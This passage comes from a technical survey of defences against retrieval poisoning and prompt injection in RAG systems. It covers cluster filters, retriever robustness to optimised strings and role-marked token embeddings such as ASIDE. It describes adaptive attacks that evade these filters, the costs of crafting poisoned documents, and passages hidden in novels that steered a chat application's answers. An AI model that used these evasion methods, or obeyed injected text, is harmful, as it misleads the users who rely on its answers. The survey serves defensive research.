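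*GuardRAG* illustrates the method with a question about an award that a football statistics body gave to Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. Five poisoned passages called him the world's best defender, although he had been voted the best goalkeeper. Each poisoned passage was between 0.32 and 0.36 from its nearest neighbour, while each of the other five passages was at least 0.61 from its own. The threshold was 0.49, so only the poisoned passages formed a cluster. GuardRAG deleted them, and the generator answered correctly.

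A separate test on HotpotQA shows what retrieving more documents contributes. The attacker inserted three documents per question, and Llama-2-13B was the generator.

| System | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five documents, no filter | 76% | 22% |
| Ten documents, no filter | 74% | 26% |
| Five documents, filter | 8% | 60% |
| Ten documents, filter | 3% | 86% |

Extra documents barely helped without the filter. With it, they replaced the ones it had deleted, which raised accuracy by 26 points.

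With five poisoned documents per question, the attack success rate against GuardRAG averaged 1% to 8% for black-box PoisonedRAG, depending on the benchmark, and 6% to 16% for the white-box version. These averages cover six generators, including GPT-5. The false-positive rate was at most 10% in these tests. GuardRAG took 7.7 seconds per question, compared with 11.3 for ReliabilityRAG, and used about a fifth as many language-model tokens.

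### TRIS: keeping the largest cluster

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, September 2026) keeps the largest cluster of similar documents instead of removing it, and drops the rest. The system retrieves 50 documents so that five poisoned ones are a small minority. It re-embeds the documents with MiniLM, a small embedding model unrelated to the retriever. The reasoning is that an attacker tunes documents to the retriever's embedding space, and a second model may place them elsewhere.

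Clustering is the first of three layers. The second removes documents whose first 20 tokens nearly repeat the question. The third, which is optional, has a language model answer the question without the retrieved documents, then removes documents that clearly contradict that answer. It keeps a document if the comparison is inconclusive.

The first two layers, which check for a repeated question and cluster similar documents, cut the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. Most of that reduction came from the check for a repeated question, which alone lowered the rate on Natural Questions to 4%. Clustering alone lowered it to 33%.

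Bin Munir and colleagues also tested whether clustering in the second embedding space mattered, using documents that reworded the question. The attack success rate was 32% on Natural Questions and 44% on HotpotQA when they clustered in the second space, and 33% and 53% when they clustered in the retriever's own space. Neither difference was statistically significant, and they report this as a negative result about their own design.

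The documents were reworded to evade the second layer, making this an adaptive attack. Rewording barely affected retrieval, with an average of 4.97 of the five documents still reaching the top 50 on Natural Questions. The attack succeeded 45% of the time without a defence and 32% with the first two layers, which let through half of the poisoned documents. Adding the third layer reduced the success rate to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but it added 16 to 19 seconds per question to a process that otherwise takes about a third of a second.

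To save time, an operator can run the third layer only when the first two disagree, which happened for 21% of HotpotQA questions. But a poisoned document that passes both layers causes no disagreement, so the third layer could be skipped when it is most needed.

TRIS fails when the system retrieves only five documents, with attack success rates of 85% to 93%. Bin Munir and colleagues blame unreliable clustering of so few documents. TRIS's fallback rule may matter more. When the filters reject every document, TRIS passes all of them to the generator. If five poisoned documents fill all five slots, the filters would be right to reject them all, but the rule would still let them through.

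Their comparison with TrustRAG is hard to interpret because they describe TrustRAG as ranking documents by a learned trust score, whereas Zhou and colleagues describe a clustering method that needs no training.

### One or two poisoned documents

A single poisoned document has no similar documents to cluster with, and attacks such as CorruptRAG and SilentRetrieval need only one. TrustRAG is designed to leave such cases to its second stage. With one poisoned document among five on Natural Questions, the first stage had an F1 score of 3% and deleted 14% of the honest documents. Deleting 14% of all documents at random would have given an F1 score of about 16%.

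RAGDefender can delete an honest document and keep the poisoned one. Suppose one poisoned document differs from four similar honest ones, and the word count indicates that the smaller cluster is poisoned. RAGDefender then correctly estimates that there is one poisoned document, but it looks for it in the most similar pair, which consists of two honest documents, and deletes one of them. It also deletes at least one document when there is no attack, because the smaller of two clusters always contains at least one document. Kim and colleagues found little harm from this on Natural Questions, where accuracy fell by 2% with Gemini and not at all with the other generators. They also report a 20% success rate for a single poisoned document on HotpotQA, but don't give the rate without the defence.

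GuardRAG never deletes a cluster of fewer than three documents. If an attacker inserts two documents, the filter will therefore keep both unless they join a cluster with legitimate ones. If the legitimate documents form a separate cluster, GuardRAG deletes it, leaving the two poisoned documents with fewer legitimate ones to compete against.

TRIS has a better chance in principle, because it keeps the majority whatever the minority looks like. Its test with one poisoned document can't confirm this, since the attack succeeded on 0% of questions even without a defence.

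### Poisoned documents that differ

An attacker who knows about these filters can vary the documents. Zhou and colleagues tried this by changing the meaning, logic and style of PoisonedRAG's documents. With two to five varied documents per question, attacks on TrustRAG succeeded 5% to 9% of the time, compared with 1% to 2% for the standard documents. These rates are for TrustRAG's two stages together, so the second stage may have caught documents that the clustering missed. CRCP succeeded against TrustRAG on most questions.

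*GuardRAG* describes two adaptive attacks. In one, the attacker splits five poisoned documents into a group of three and a group of two with different meanings. GuardRAG cut the attack's success rate from 76% to 6% and removed 99% of the poisoned documents. But it deletes only one cluster per question, so if the two groups had formed separate clusters, it could have removed at most three of the five documents. The documents must nearly always have ended up in the same cluster, so the attack failed to create the variety it was meant to test.

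In the stronger attack, the attacker writes 15 candidate documents and uses feedback from GuardRAG to choose five that are spread out but still retrievable. GuardRAG reduced the attack's success rate from 77% to 23%, and accuracy was 64%. The 23% success rate is several times higher than the rate for documents written without knowledge of the filter.

Kim and colleagues tested RAGDefender on MS MARCO against an attacker who made the poisoned documents less similar to each other. There were twice as many poisoned documents as honest ones. RAGDefender cut the attack's success rate from 97% to 15%. Attacks using synonyms and paraphrasing succeeded 12% and 8% of the time against the defence. In another test, several groups of documents each promoted a different wrong answer, such as London, New York or Seoul as the capital of France. RAGDefender cut the success rate of this attack from 99% to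 18%. None of these attackers used RAGDefender's output to choose documents, and Kim and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

A poisoned document can also resemble the genuine ones instead of the other poisoned ones. Bin Munir and colleagues describe a HotpotQA document that imitated a Wikipedia passage and changed only the name that answered the question. It was clustered with the genuine documents, didn't repeat the question and was plausible enough to pass the third layer. They attribute most of TRIS's remaining 14% attack success rate on HotpotQA to documents like this.

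### Honest documents that look alike

The redundancy assumption fails when newspapers print the same agency report, as they often do. Suppose ten news sites carry one report that a company has appointed a new chief executive. K-means would split the copies into two groups, both with nearly identical embeddings and wording, so TrustRAG could delete all ten. The generator would then answer from its training data and name the previous chief executive.

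GuardRAG removes near-duplicates before clustering, so it can handle exact copies. Adding them to clean search results left accuracy at 90%. Adding paraphrases of correct passages instead lowered accuracy to 72%, because the paraphrases were different enough to pass the duplicate check but similar enough to form a cluster. GuardRAG deleted 36% of the legitimate documents in this test. Many news sites shorten or rewrite agency reports, so syndicated news may be closer to paraphrases than to exact copies. An attacker might exploit this by publishing paraphrases of a true document, so that the filter deletes them and the original but keeps a single false document.

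Clean and poisoned documents can also end up in the same cluster. For a question about which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in, GuardRAG retrieved five poisoned passages, four clean ones and a page of apartment listings. The largest gap put the threshold at 0.697, and the first nine documents formed one cluster, which GuardRAG deleted. The generator still named the right county, presumably from its training data, since only the apartment listings were left.

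GuardRAG has a limit that is meant to prevent such deletions. It doesn't cluster the documents if the threshold is above 0.702, which is 80% of the average distance (0.877) between honest documents in a separate sample. The honest documents in the attack tests were only about 0.67 apart, which would give a limit of 0.54. That lower limit would have kept the four honest passages about Macungie, but also the five poisoned ones.

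Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SeCon-RAG*, criticise cluster filters for discarding useful documents and add a second filter. The clustering filter flags documents very close to the centre of their cluster. (The printed formula selects documents far from the centre, which contradicts the text and is probably an error.) The second filter uses a language model to extract the people, purposes and relationships in each document and compares them with those in a few documents known to be correct. SeCon-RAG deletes a document at this stage only if both filters flag it.

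If each filter wrongly flagged 15% of honest documents and their errors were independent, deleting only the documents that both flagged would remove about 2% of honest documents. But if each caught 90% of poisoned documents, the two together would catch only 81%, and an attacker would have to evade just one of them. The second filter also takes a lot of compute. Because this stage runs before retrieval, a language model would have to process all 2.7 million passages in the full Natural Questions collection.

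## Instruction-tuned embedding models in the retriever

Most of the defences so far leave the retriever unchanged and check what it returns. An operator can also replace the retriever. Many of the best-ranked retrievers are now instruction-tuned embedding models, which take a written task description along with the question. This description only affects what the retriever looks for and does not make it handle instructions in documents more safely.

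### How a task description changes the search

Older retrievers give a question the same embedding whatever the user wants to find. For "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", a question-answering system should retrieve a passage that names the person, while a system that merges duplicate forum posts should retrieve another question with the same meaning. INSTRUCTOR, which Hongjin Su and colleagues released in 2022, popularised describing the task to the embedding model. They trained it on 330 datasets with written instructions and attached a task description to documents as well as questions.

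Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding (2025) is a more recent example, a decoder-only language model adapted to produce embeddings. The operator puts the task description in front of the question, and the model's internal vector at the last token becomes the embedding. Because the description comes first, it can influence every token of the question. Documents get no description, so the operator can embed a collection once and use it for several tasks.

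Developers usually train such models by contrastive learning. They show the model a question with its description, one document that suits the task and several that don't, and try to reduce this loss:

loss = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ)]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the question and the right document, the sum covers all the documents, and τ is a small constant. Suppose τ is 0.1, the right document scores 0.8, and two others score 0.7 and 0.5. The fraction in brackets is then 0.71 and the loss is 0.35. If training raises the right document's score to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.14. When the training data contains similar questions with different descriptions and different right documents, the model has to use the description to achieve a low loss.

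The toy example from the first section can show the effect. Suppose the question's vector is still (1, 2, 2) with the description "find passages that answer this question", but (2, 1, 2) with "find questions that have the same meaning". The table gives the cosine similarities.

| Document | Vector | "Find passages that answer this question" | "Find questions that have the same meaning" |
|---|---|---|---|
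| Honest document on OpenAI's leadership | (4, 4, 2) | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Poisoned document naming Tim Cook | (2, 3, 6) | 0.952 | 0.905 |
| A forum post asking "Who runs OpenAI?" | (6, 2, 3) | 0.762 | 0.952 |

The document vectors stay the same, but the new description moves the forum post from last place to first. The poisoned document still ranks first under the question-answering description.

The task description does not label any part of a document as data or as a command. The retriever embeds a document with a hidden instruction the same way as any other, and outputs only a similarity score. If the score is high enough, the generator receives the whole text, including the instruction. Separating data from commands has to happen inside the generator, where role-marked token embeddings act.

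If an operator uses a description such as "find accurate passages from reliable sources", the model might only favour passages that sound reliable because, like a cross-encoder, it learned to score relevance, not truth.

### Eight retrievers against optimised strings

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, tested whether newer retrievers are harder to poison. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who tested ReliabilityRAG.) They compared two retrievers that take no task description with six that do. Those six are all built on large language models, and the team used the developers' default descriptions for them.

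The attacker had white-box access to the retriever and tuned either 10 or 50 strings on a set of training questions. Each string was 50 tokens long, mixed fragments of several languages and contained no message. The researchers added the strings to the collection and measured the share of new questions for which at least one string reached the top 20 results. They repeated each test with five random seeds. The table shows the averages for 50 strings.

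| Retriever | Parameters | Task description | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 110 million | No | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 561 million | No | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 8 billion | Yes | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| Linq | 7 billion | Yes | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| GTE | 7 billion | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ReasonIR | 8 billion | Yes | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
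| DIVER | 4 billion | Yes | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| ReasonEmbed | 8 billion | Yes | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |

The six newer models did far better than Contriever, but their results varied widely. DIVER and ReasonEmbed, both trained for questions that require reasoning, did worse on MS MARCO than BGE-M3, although BGE-M3 is much smaller and takes no description.

Li and colleagues also tested the strings tuned for each retriever on each of the others. The success rate was below 1% for every pair of models on all three benchmarks, even when the target was Contriever. An attacker without access to the retriever therefore gains almost nothing by directly reusing strings made for another model. The researchers did not test an attacker who first trains a copy of the target model and tunes strings on the copy, which they warn could work much better.

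### Why Contriever is a poor baseline

Much of the apparent improvement comes from comparing the newer models with Contriever. On Natural Questions, switching from Contriever to BGE-M3 lowers the attack's success rate by 74 percentage points without any task description. Switching from BGE-M3 to Qwen3-Embedding lowers it by another 16 points.

In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2025) examined this weakness by testing GASLITE, a white-box attack, on nine popular retrievers. When the attacker knew only the subject of the questions, such as Harry Potter, a single passage reached the top ten results for every test question on Contriever. The other models were harder to attack, though how much harder varied widely.

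One reason is that Contriever ranks documents by dot product, which rewards long vectors. GASLITE's passages had an average dot product of 3.45 with their target questions on Contriever, compared with 1.41 for passages that only repeated the question.

Another result supports this explanation. Ben-Tov and Sharif applied a norm test to a version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO. An adaptive attacker who kept the vectors short enough to pass reached the top ten for only 9.6% of questions on the chosen subjects. They expect a better attack could raise this figure.

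Dot-product scoring is only part of the explanation, because some other dot-product models limited how long the attacker could make the vectors. Contriever was also unusually vulnerable to passages that just listed sample questions. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest this may be because the standard version was never trained on MS MARCO's questions.

Contriever is the retriever in many of the experiments described so far, including those on PoisonedRAG, SilentRetrieval and GRADA. Success rates for optimised strings on Contriever probably overstate the danger to an operator who uses another retriever. Success rates for fluent false documents may not overstate it in the same way.

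### Instructions, size or architecture

The comparison by Li and colleagues can't show whether task descriptions protect against poisoning. The six newer models take descriptions, but they are also at least seven times the size of BGE-M3, produce longer embeddings, use a different architecture and were trained on different data. The study didn't include a large model trained without descriptions or test the newer models with the descriptions removed.

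Model size also has some effect. Among the three Qwen3-Embedding models, all of which take descriptions, the attack success rate on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 11.0% for the one with 8 billion. On Natural Questions, however, the 4-billion model did slightly better than the largest one.

The smallest Qwen3-Embedding model, which uses descriptions, and BGE-M3, which doesn't, are the most closely matched pair. They are about the same size, produce 1,024 numbers per text, and use cosine similarity. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded on 25.1% of questions with the Qwen3 model and 55.0% with BGE-M3. The descriptions could explain the difference, but so could the architecture or the training data.

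Li and colleagues tried to isolate two other possible causes. GTE, the model with an attack success rate of zero, lets each token draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. When they converted the smallest Qwen3 model to work this way and trained it on MS MARCO, it did not become consistently more robust. They suggest the conversion may need far more training. GTE's developers have not published enough about its training to explain its result.

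The other possible cause is how closely a model packs its embeddings together. In some models, even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity, so all the embeddings point in roughly the same direction and one string can be close to many questions. On MS MARCO, models with a higher average similarity between random documents were easier to poison, with a correlation of 0.91 across seven retrievers. Ben-Tov and Sharif saw a similar pattern among the models they tested.

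To test whether this was a cause, Li and colleagues trained the small Qwen3 model to spread its embeddings out. The average similarity between documents on a financial benchmark fell from 0.80 to 0.14, and search quality stayed the same. But the model was no more robust to misspelled or reworded questions. They do not report testing the retrained model against poisoning, so the link with poisoning remains a correlation.

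A direct test would be to train the same model twice on the same data, with and without task descriptions, and attack both versions. Until someone does this, an operator can choose a retriever because it resisted a particular attack, but has no good reason to attribute that resistance to the instructions.

### When the attacker knows the question

Chang and colleagues tested eight embedding models on FiQA, a collection of about 58,000 financial documents, and found that newer, larger and commercial models gave no protection. Their attack placed a poisoned document in the top five results for nearly every target question on all eight models, although in another test in the same paper the success rate against OpenAI's model was 80%.

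The two studies seem to disagree about GTE because they use the name for different models. Li and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that takes task descriptions, while Chang and colleagues tested one with 139 million parameters. But both teams tested the largest Qwen3-Embedding model, and against it the attack by Chang and colleagues worked on nearly every question, while the attack by Li and colleagues rarely worked.

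Different targets explain most of this gap. Chang and colleagues wrote one document for each question and knew the question's wording, while Li and colleagues used 50 strings against thousands of questions that the attacker hadn't seen. On Natural Questions, a success rate of 5.2% means that the 50 strings reached about 180 of the 3,452 questions, or between three and four per string. With Chang and colleagues' method, 50 documents would reach fewer questions, about 50, but the success rate would be nearly 100% because the attacker would choose which questions to target. Li and colleagues' attack had an easier target in one respect, because it only had to reach the top 20.

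The two studies also gave attackers different access. Li and colleagues gave theirs either the retriever's parameters or no access at all, while the attacker in the other study could only query the embedding model, which anyone can do with a commercial service. Preparing a document cost $0.21 with services from OpenAI and Voyage AI and $0.76 with one from Alibaba, so targeting 100 questions would cost between $21 and $76. With an open model, the attacker pays only for computing time, which was under eight minutes per document for the smallest Qwen3 model on one high-end graphics processor.

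Ben-Tov and Sharif ran GASLITE on the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO with three kinds of attacker, keeping the attack and the retrievers the same. The results show how much the attacker's knowledge of the questions matters. The last two rows are for tests on questions the attacker hadn't seen.

| What the attacker knew | Passages inserted | Share of questions with a poisoned passage in the top ten |
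|---|---|---|
| The exact question | 1 per question | 100% on all nine retrievers |
| The subject, with sample questions | 10 per subject | Over 50% on six of nine retrievers |
| Sample questions on all kinds of subjects | 100 | 5% to 20% on most retrievers |

The attack on known questions also succeeded every time on three models with newer designs, including the smallest Qwen3-Embedding model. The low rates Li and colleagues measured are therefore reassuring only about an attacker who wants to appear in searches on every subject. An attacker who wants to change the answer to one question, or to questions about one company, has a much easier task.

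GASLITE also casts doubt on the rate of zero for GTE. Li and colleagues describe their white-box setting as an upper bound on attack performance, but that is true only if the attacker uses the best available method. They used an improved version of the search method from Zhong and colleagues. When Ben-Tov and Sharif ran the older attack on known questions, it reached the top ten for 35% of them on the retriever E5 and 27% on GTR-T5, while GASLITE reached 100% on both. GTE might therefore also be vulnerable to a stronger attack, but Ben-Tov and Sharif did not test the 7-billion-parameter model.

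Keeping the task description secret would probably add little protection. It would leave the attacker slightly unsure where the question's vector lies, as rewording the question does. When Chang and colleagues reworded questions before retrieval, the attack lost less than 10% of its success on most collections, and it recovered fully once the attacker prepared for several wordings at once. Also, many operators will use the developer's default description, which is public.

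An attacker doesn't need to know the collection either. Ben-Tov and Sharif took ten passages they had made for Harry Potter questions on MS MARCO and hid them in the text of the seven novels. They loaded the books into Open WebUI, a chat application that uses a small retriever called MiniLM by default. At least one passage reached the generator for 13 of 20 new questions, and seven answers repeated the passages' hostile view of the character.

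None of these retrieval tests included a re-ranker. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that re-ranking or hybrid retrieval might weaken their attack.

### Better search also finds harmful text

Instruction-tuned models are popular because they find relevant documents more reliably. Across 13 benchmarks, Li and colleagues measured an average nDCG@10 of 0.62 to 0.65 for the three general-purpose models with task descriptions, compared with 0.50 for BGE-M3 and 0.47 for Contriever.

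Instruction tuning could help either the defender or the attacker when false documents are fluent. A better retriever should score accurate passages higher, which raises the score a poisoned document needs to be retrieved. But it should also score a false passage higher if it answers the question directly. Li and colleagues tested poisoning only with meaningless strings, so their results don't show which effect is larger.

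Precision also creates a risk when the user is malicious. BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025), in *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, gave harmful requests to six leading retrievers. Most selected a relevant harmful passage for more than half of the requests. A user could also pick out a particular harmful passage by writing a more detailed instruction. Llama 3, a generator trained to refuse dangerous requests, could fulfil them when given such passages.

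An operator who switches to an instruction-tuned retriever should check what the collection already contains, because a retriever that follows descriptions closely will also follow harmful ones unless its developers have trained it not to. This risk differs from retrieval poisoning because nobody has to insert a document.

### Training a retriever on poisoned documents

A retriever can also learn from examples of poison. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, used this as the first layer of a two-layer defence. (It is unrelated to the RAGuard filter that compares two halves of a document.) They started with MiniLM and used no task descriptions. A language model rewrote honest passages in three ways, by adding invented facts, by reversing facts or by introducing faulty reasoning. The retriever then learned to rank each honest passage above its rewritten version, using the same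 kind of loss as RevPRAG:

loss = max(0, s(poisoned) − s(honest) + 0.2)

If the honest passage has a similarity of 0.80 to the question and the poisoned one has a similarity of 0.75, the loss is 0.15. The loss is zero when the honest passage's similarity is at least 0.2 higher.

This method is meant to train a retriever to distinguish true answers from false ones, which ordinary training on relevance doesn't do. But a small embedding model has little general knowledge for judging facts. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it might instead learn the style of the rewritten passages, or memorise which passages are correct for the training questions.

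The retriever was tested on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini as the generator. An attack counted as successful if the poisoned document outranked the honest one and misled the generator. The success rates cover only questions for which a poisoned document was among the retrieved candidates. The table converts these rates into numbers of questions.

| Share of documents poisoned | Questions counted | Successful attacks, ordinary training | Successful attacks, training on poison |
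|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 2 (6.1%) | 3 (9.1%) |
| 10% | 69 | 7 (10.1%) | 5 (7.2%) |
| 20% | 139 | 4 (2.9%) | 9 (6.5%) |
| 30% | 190 | 10 (5.3%) | 13 (6.8%) |

Kumar and colleagues write in their summary that the training reduces attack success, but it did so only when 10% of the documents were poisoned. Across all four conditions, 30 attacks succeeded against the specially trained retriever and 23 against the ordinary one. These counts are small and come from one run per condition, so they don't show that the training does harm, but they give no evidence that it helps.

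The training did improve ordinary search. With 10% of the documents poisoned, the right document appeared in the top five for 31.9% of questions, up from 25.9%. The benefit may not carry over to other collections. On a medical benchmark, where both retrievers found the right document for only about 2% of questions, the attack success rate barely changed, from 0.8% to 0.7%. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that the retriever would work on new subjects, and they have not tested it against PoisonedRAG. Their threat model also excludes strings tuned with white-box access.

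The second layer, called the Zero-Knowledge Inference Patch (ZKIP), does most of the work. The generator answers the question from all five retrieved documents, then answers it again five times, leaving out a different document each time. Each document gets a score:

suspicion = (1 − s) + 0.5 × max(ΔH, 0)

Here *s* is the similarity between the answers with and without the document, and ΔH is how much the generator's uncertainty falls when the document is left out. ZKIP removes the document with the highest score before the generator writes the final answer. If leaving out the passage about Tim Cook changes the answer to "Sam Altman", *s* might be 0.6. If the generator's uncertainty also falls by 0.2, the passage scores 0.5. A page about apple orchards that makes no difference scores 0.

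With ZKIP, no attack succeeded in any tested condition. For the ordinary retriever, successful attacks fell from seven to none with 10% poisoning and from ten to none with 30%. The generator has to run six times before it writes the final answer, though an operator can save time by generating the five extra answers together.

ZKIP can also remove a clean document if no other document contains the right answer, because leaving it out changes the answer too. When 30% of the documents were poisoned, adding ZKIP to the specially trained retriever lowered the share of questions with the right document in the top five from 31.8% to 27.4%.

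The main tests had at most one poisoned document among the five. If two poisoned passages name Tim Cook, leaving out either one may not change the answer. Both could then get low scores, and ZKIP might remove a clean document instead. Kumar and colleagues propose removing several documents one at a time, but have not yet tested this.

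## Token embeddings that mark retrieved text as data

With role-marked token embeddings, the generator can learn to follow the user's words and treat a retrieved page's words only as content.

### One word, one vector

A language model stores a table with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. In Llama 3.1 8B, the table has about 128,000 rows of 4,096 numbers each. When the model processes a text, it looks up the row for each token.

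If a user writes "please send me a summary" and a retrieved page includes the words "our shops send parcels on Mondays", the token "send" gets the same embedding both times, because the lookup depends only on the token. The model also receives each token's position, but the same position can hold part of a request in one prompt and part of a web page in the next.

Later layers mix in information from the surrounding tokens, so the model can often infer which text is the request. Operators help by putting markers around retrieved text. In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024; not the team behind ADMIT) warn that the information may fade in a long prompt because only a few tokens carry it, and that an attacker may copy the markers into a document. Penman (2026), in *Semantic Overlays*, points out that attackers can't forge a model's reserved markers, because the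 software that splits text into tokens keeps them out of documents. But those markers show only where each turn of a conversation begins and ends, and everything inside a turn is ordinary text.

### What separation means and how SEP measures it

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, treat a model as a function *g* with two inputs, the instructions *s* and the data *d*. They add a short extra request *x*, called a probe, to the data and then to the instructions, and compare the model's answers:

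separation = average of D[g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d)]

D measures how much the two sets of possible answers differ. A model that simply joined its two inputs would respond the same way in both cases and score 0.

A model can produce far too many different answers for anyone to calculate this exactly. Zverev and colleagues therefore built a test called SEP, short for "Should it be Executed or Processed?", which looks for a single word. In one of its 9,160 items, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the reply, the model has almost certainly answered the probe. The test produces two scores:

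utility = (probes answered when placed in the instructions) / (all items)

separation = (probes answered in the instructions but not in the data) / (probes answered in the instructions)

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they are in the instructions, and also answers 20 of those 80 when they are in the data instead. Its utility is 80%. Its separation is 75%, because it did not answer 60 of those 80 probes when they were in the data.

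The 2024 study tested nine models, all now old, and their separation scores ranged from 13% to 73%. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score from 21% to 95%, although GPT-4 had also generated much of the test. Fine-tuning raised the average for seven open models to 95.5%, but their average utility fell from 68% to 50%.

A high separation score can therefore be misleading, because a model that ignores most extra requests, wherever they appear, is scored only on the few it answers. A fairer measure is the product of the two scores, which is the share of all items on which the model both answered the probe when it should have and ignored it when it should have. In the example, this is 60%. The SEP probes are also harmless questions, so the test doesn't show how a model responds to an attack.

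Penman found a smaller problem in SEP's grading program, which counts a short answer even when it appears inside an unrelated word. Correcting this raised the separation score of Penman's own defence from 97.2% to 98.8%.

### ASIDE: rotating the data by 90 degrees

Three of the same researchers helped develop a method for improving separation, which Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, describe. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For data tokens, ASIDE takes the numbers in the embedding two at a time and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

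(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁)

If a token's embedding is (3, 4), its data version is (−4, 3). Both have a length of 5, and their dot product is 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0, so they are perpendicular. An embedding of 4,096 numbers has 2,048 pairs, each rotated this way.

The rotation preserves the relationships among data tokens. Suppose a second token has the embedding (4, 3), which has a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the first. Its data version is (−3, 4), and the two data versions also have a similarity of 0.96. The model can therefore reuse much of what it has learned about word meanings. An independent embedding table for data tokens would add about 524 million parameters to Llama 3.1 8B, and training it would require a lot of text with every token labelled by role.

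Zverev and colleagues tested eight angles on Qwen3 8B. Separation rose with the angle up to 90 degrees, where it peaked at 71.4%, and fell at larger angles.

### Who trains the model and who labels the text

An existing model was not trained on rotated embeddings, so its developer has to fine-tune it. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six pretrained models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, making three passes over 51,800 ordinary examples of instructions and answers. They left attacks out of the training data so that any improvement would come from the rotation. Training took at most three hours per model on eight high-end graphics processors. An operator who uses a commercial model through an online service would have to ask the provider to fine-tune it.

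In a RAG system, the operator's software labels the user's question as an instruction and every retrieved document as data. An attacker can choose the words in a document but not its label, which is never part of the text.

The protection is weaker if the software mislabels text. When Zverev and colleagues used the instruction embeddings for probes inside the data, the model answered the probes almost twice as often. A user who pastes a web page into a question could cause the same mistake. ASIDE's tests covered only single exchanges. In a longer conversation, the operator would have to decide how to label the generator's earlier replies, which might repeat text from a poisoned page.

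### Adding a learned role vector

Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), the earlier method by Wu and colleagues, adds a vector to each token's embedding instead of rotating it. ISE has one vector for each of four roles: the operator's instructions, the user's instructions, outside data and the model's own output. If the vector for data is (0.5, −1), a token embedding of (3, 4) becomes (3.5, 3). The model learns these vectors during fine-tuning. For a model with 4,096 numbers in each token embedding, they add only 16,384 parameters.

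Wu and colleagues report that ISE increased the average share of failed attacks by up to 15.75% on one benchmark and 18.68% on another.

ISE shifts every data token by the same amount in the same direction, and this shift seems to become harder to detect in later layers. Zverev and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell instruction tokens from data tokens using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Right after the embedding step, the classifiers made no errors for either ISE or ASIDE. In later layers, accuracy for ISE fell to roughly that of an ordinary model, while accuracy for ASIDE remained the highest.

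### Separation and utility

The table compares ASIDE with ordinary versions of the same models. The ordinary versions also had help identifying the data, from reserved markers around it and a prompt that explained which part was which. The last column is separation multiplied by utility.

| Model | Separation, ordinary → ASIDE | Utility, ordinary → ASIDE | Both parts right, ordinary → ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
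| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% → 81.0% | 38.8% → 39.1% | 27% → 32% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% → 80.9% | 60.3% → 61.9% | 41% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2% → 83.1% | 70.3% → 63.0% | 37% → 52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% → 64.1% | 71.7% → 72.6% | 30% → 47% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% → 71.4% | 58.9% → 66.3% | 27% → 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.0% → 92.1% | 45.0% → 25.3% | 22% → 23% |

Mistral 7B has the highest separation score but gained almost nothing in the last column, because with ASIDE it answered only a quarter of the probes in its instructions. Zverev and colleagues attribute this to an unreliable utility measure, and Mistral's score on AlpacaEval, a broader test of helpfulness, rose slightly. They describe the other changes in utility as minor, although Llama 3.1 8B lost seven points. The improvement on both Qwen models is more convincing, because their separation scores rose sharply with no loss of utility.

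ISE had no consistent effect on separation. It raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B to 65.9% but lowered that of Qwen3 8B to 34.7%.

### Fixed attacks

Zverev and colleagues also tested prompt injection, using two test sets. BIPIA hides commands in material such as emails, web pages and tables. StruQ has 208 short texts, each with an added command to print a particular word. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

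| Model | BIPIA, ordinary | BIPIA, ISE | BIPIA, ASIDE | StruQ, ordinary | StruQ, ISE | StruQ, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.0% | 19.1% | 4.8% | 44.3% | 45.7% | 43.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 15.8% | 16.3% | 3.0% | 45.3% | 44.2% | 31.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6% | 11.0% | 4.1% | 43.3% | 42.1% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.3% | 19.2% | 14.5% | 60.3% | 54.3% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.2% | 4.6% | 2.8% | 47.0% | 40.4% | 8.1% |
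| Mistral 7B | 11.1% | 3.7% | 0.5% | 33.4% | 50.4% | 9.6% |

ASIDE reduced the success of BIPIA attacks on every model, though only slightly on Qwen2.5 7B. The StruQ results were less consistent, with almost no change on Llama 2 7B or Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama 3.1 8B, the simplest StruQ attack, which adds an undisguised command to the end of the text, succeeded more often with ASIDE (36%) than without it (22%).

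ISE did little better than the ordinary models on average. Wu and colleagues, who used two of the same models, had reported gains even without attacks in the training data. The two teams trained their models differently and gave the ordinary versions different prompts and markers, which may explain the disagreement.

### Attackers who adapt

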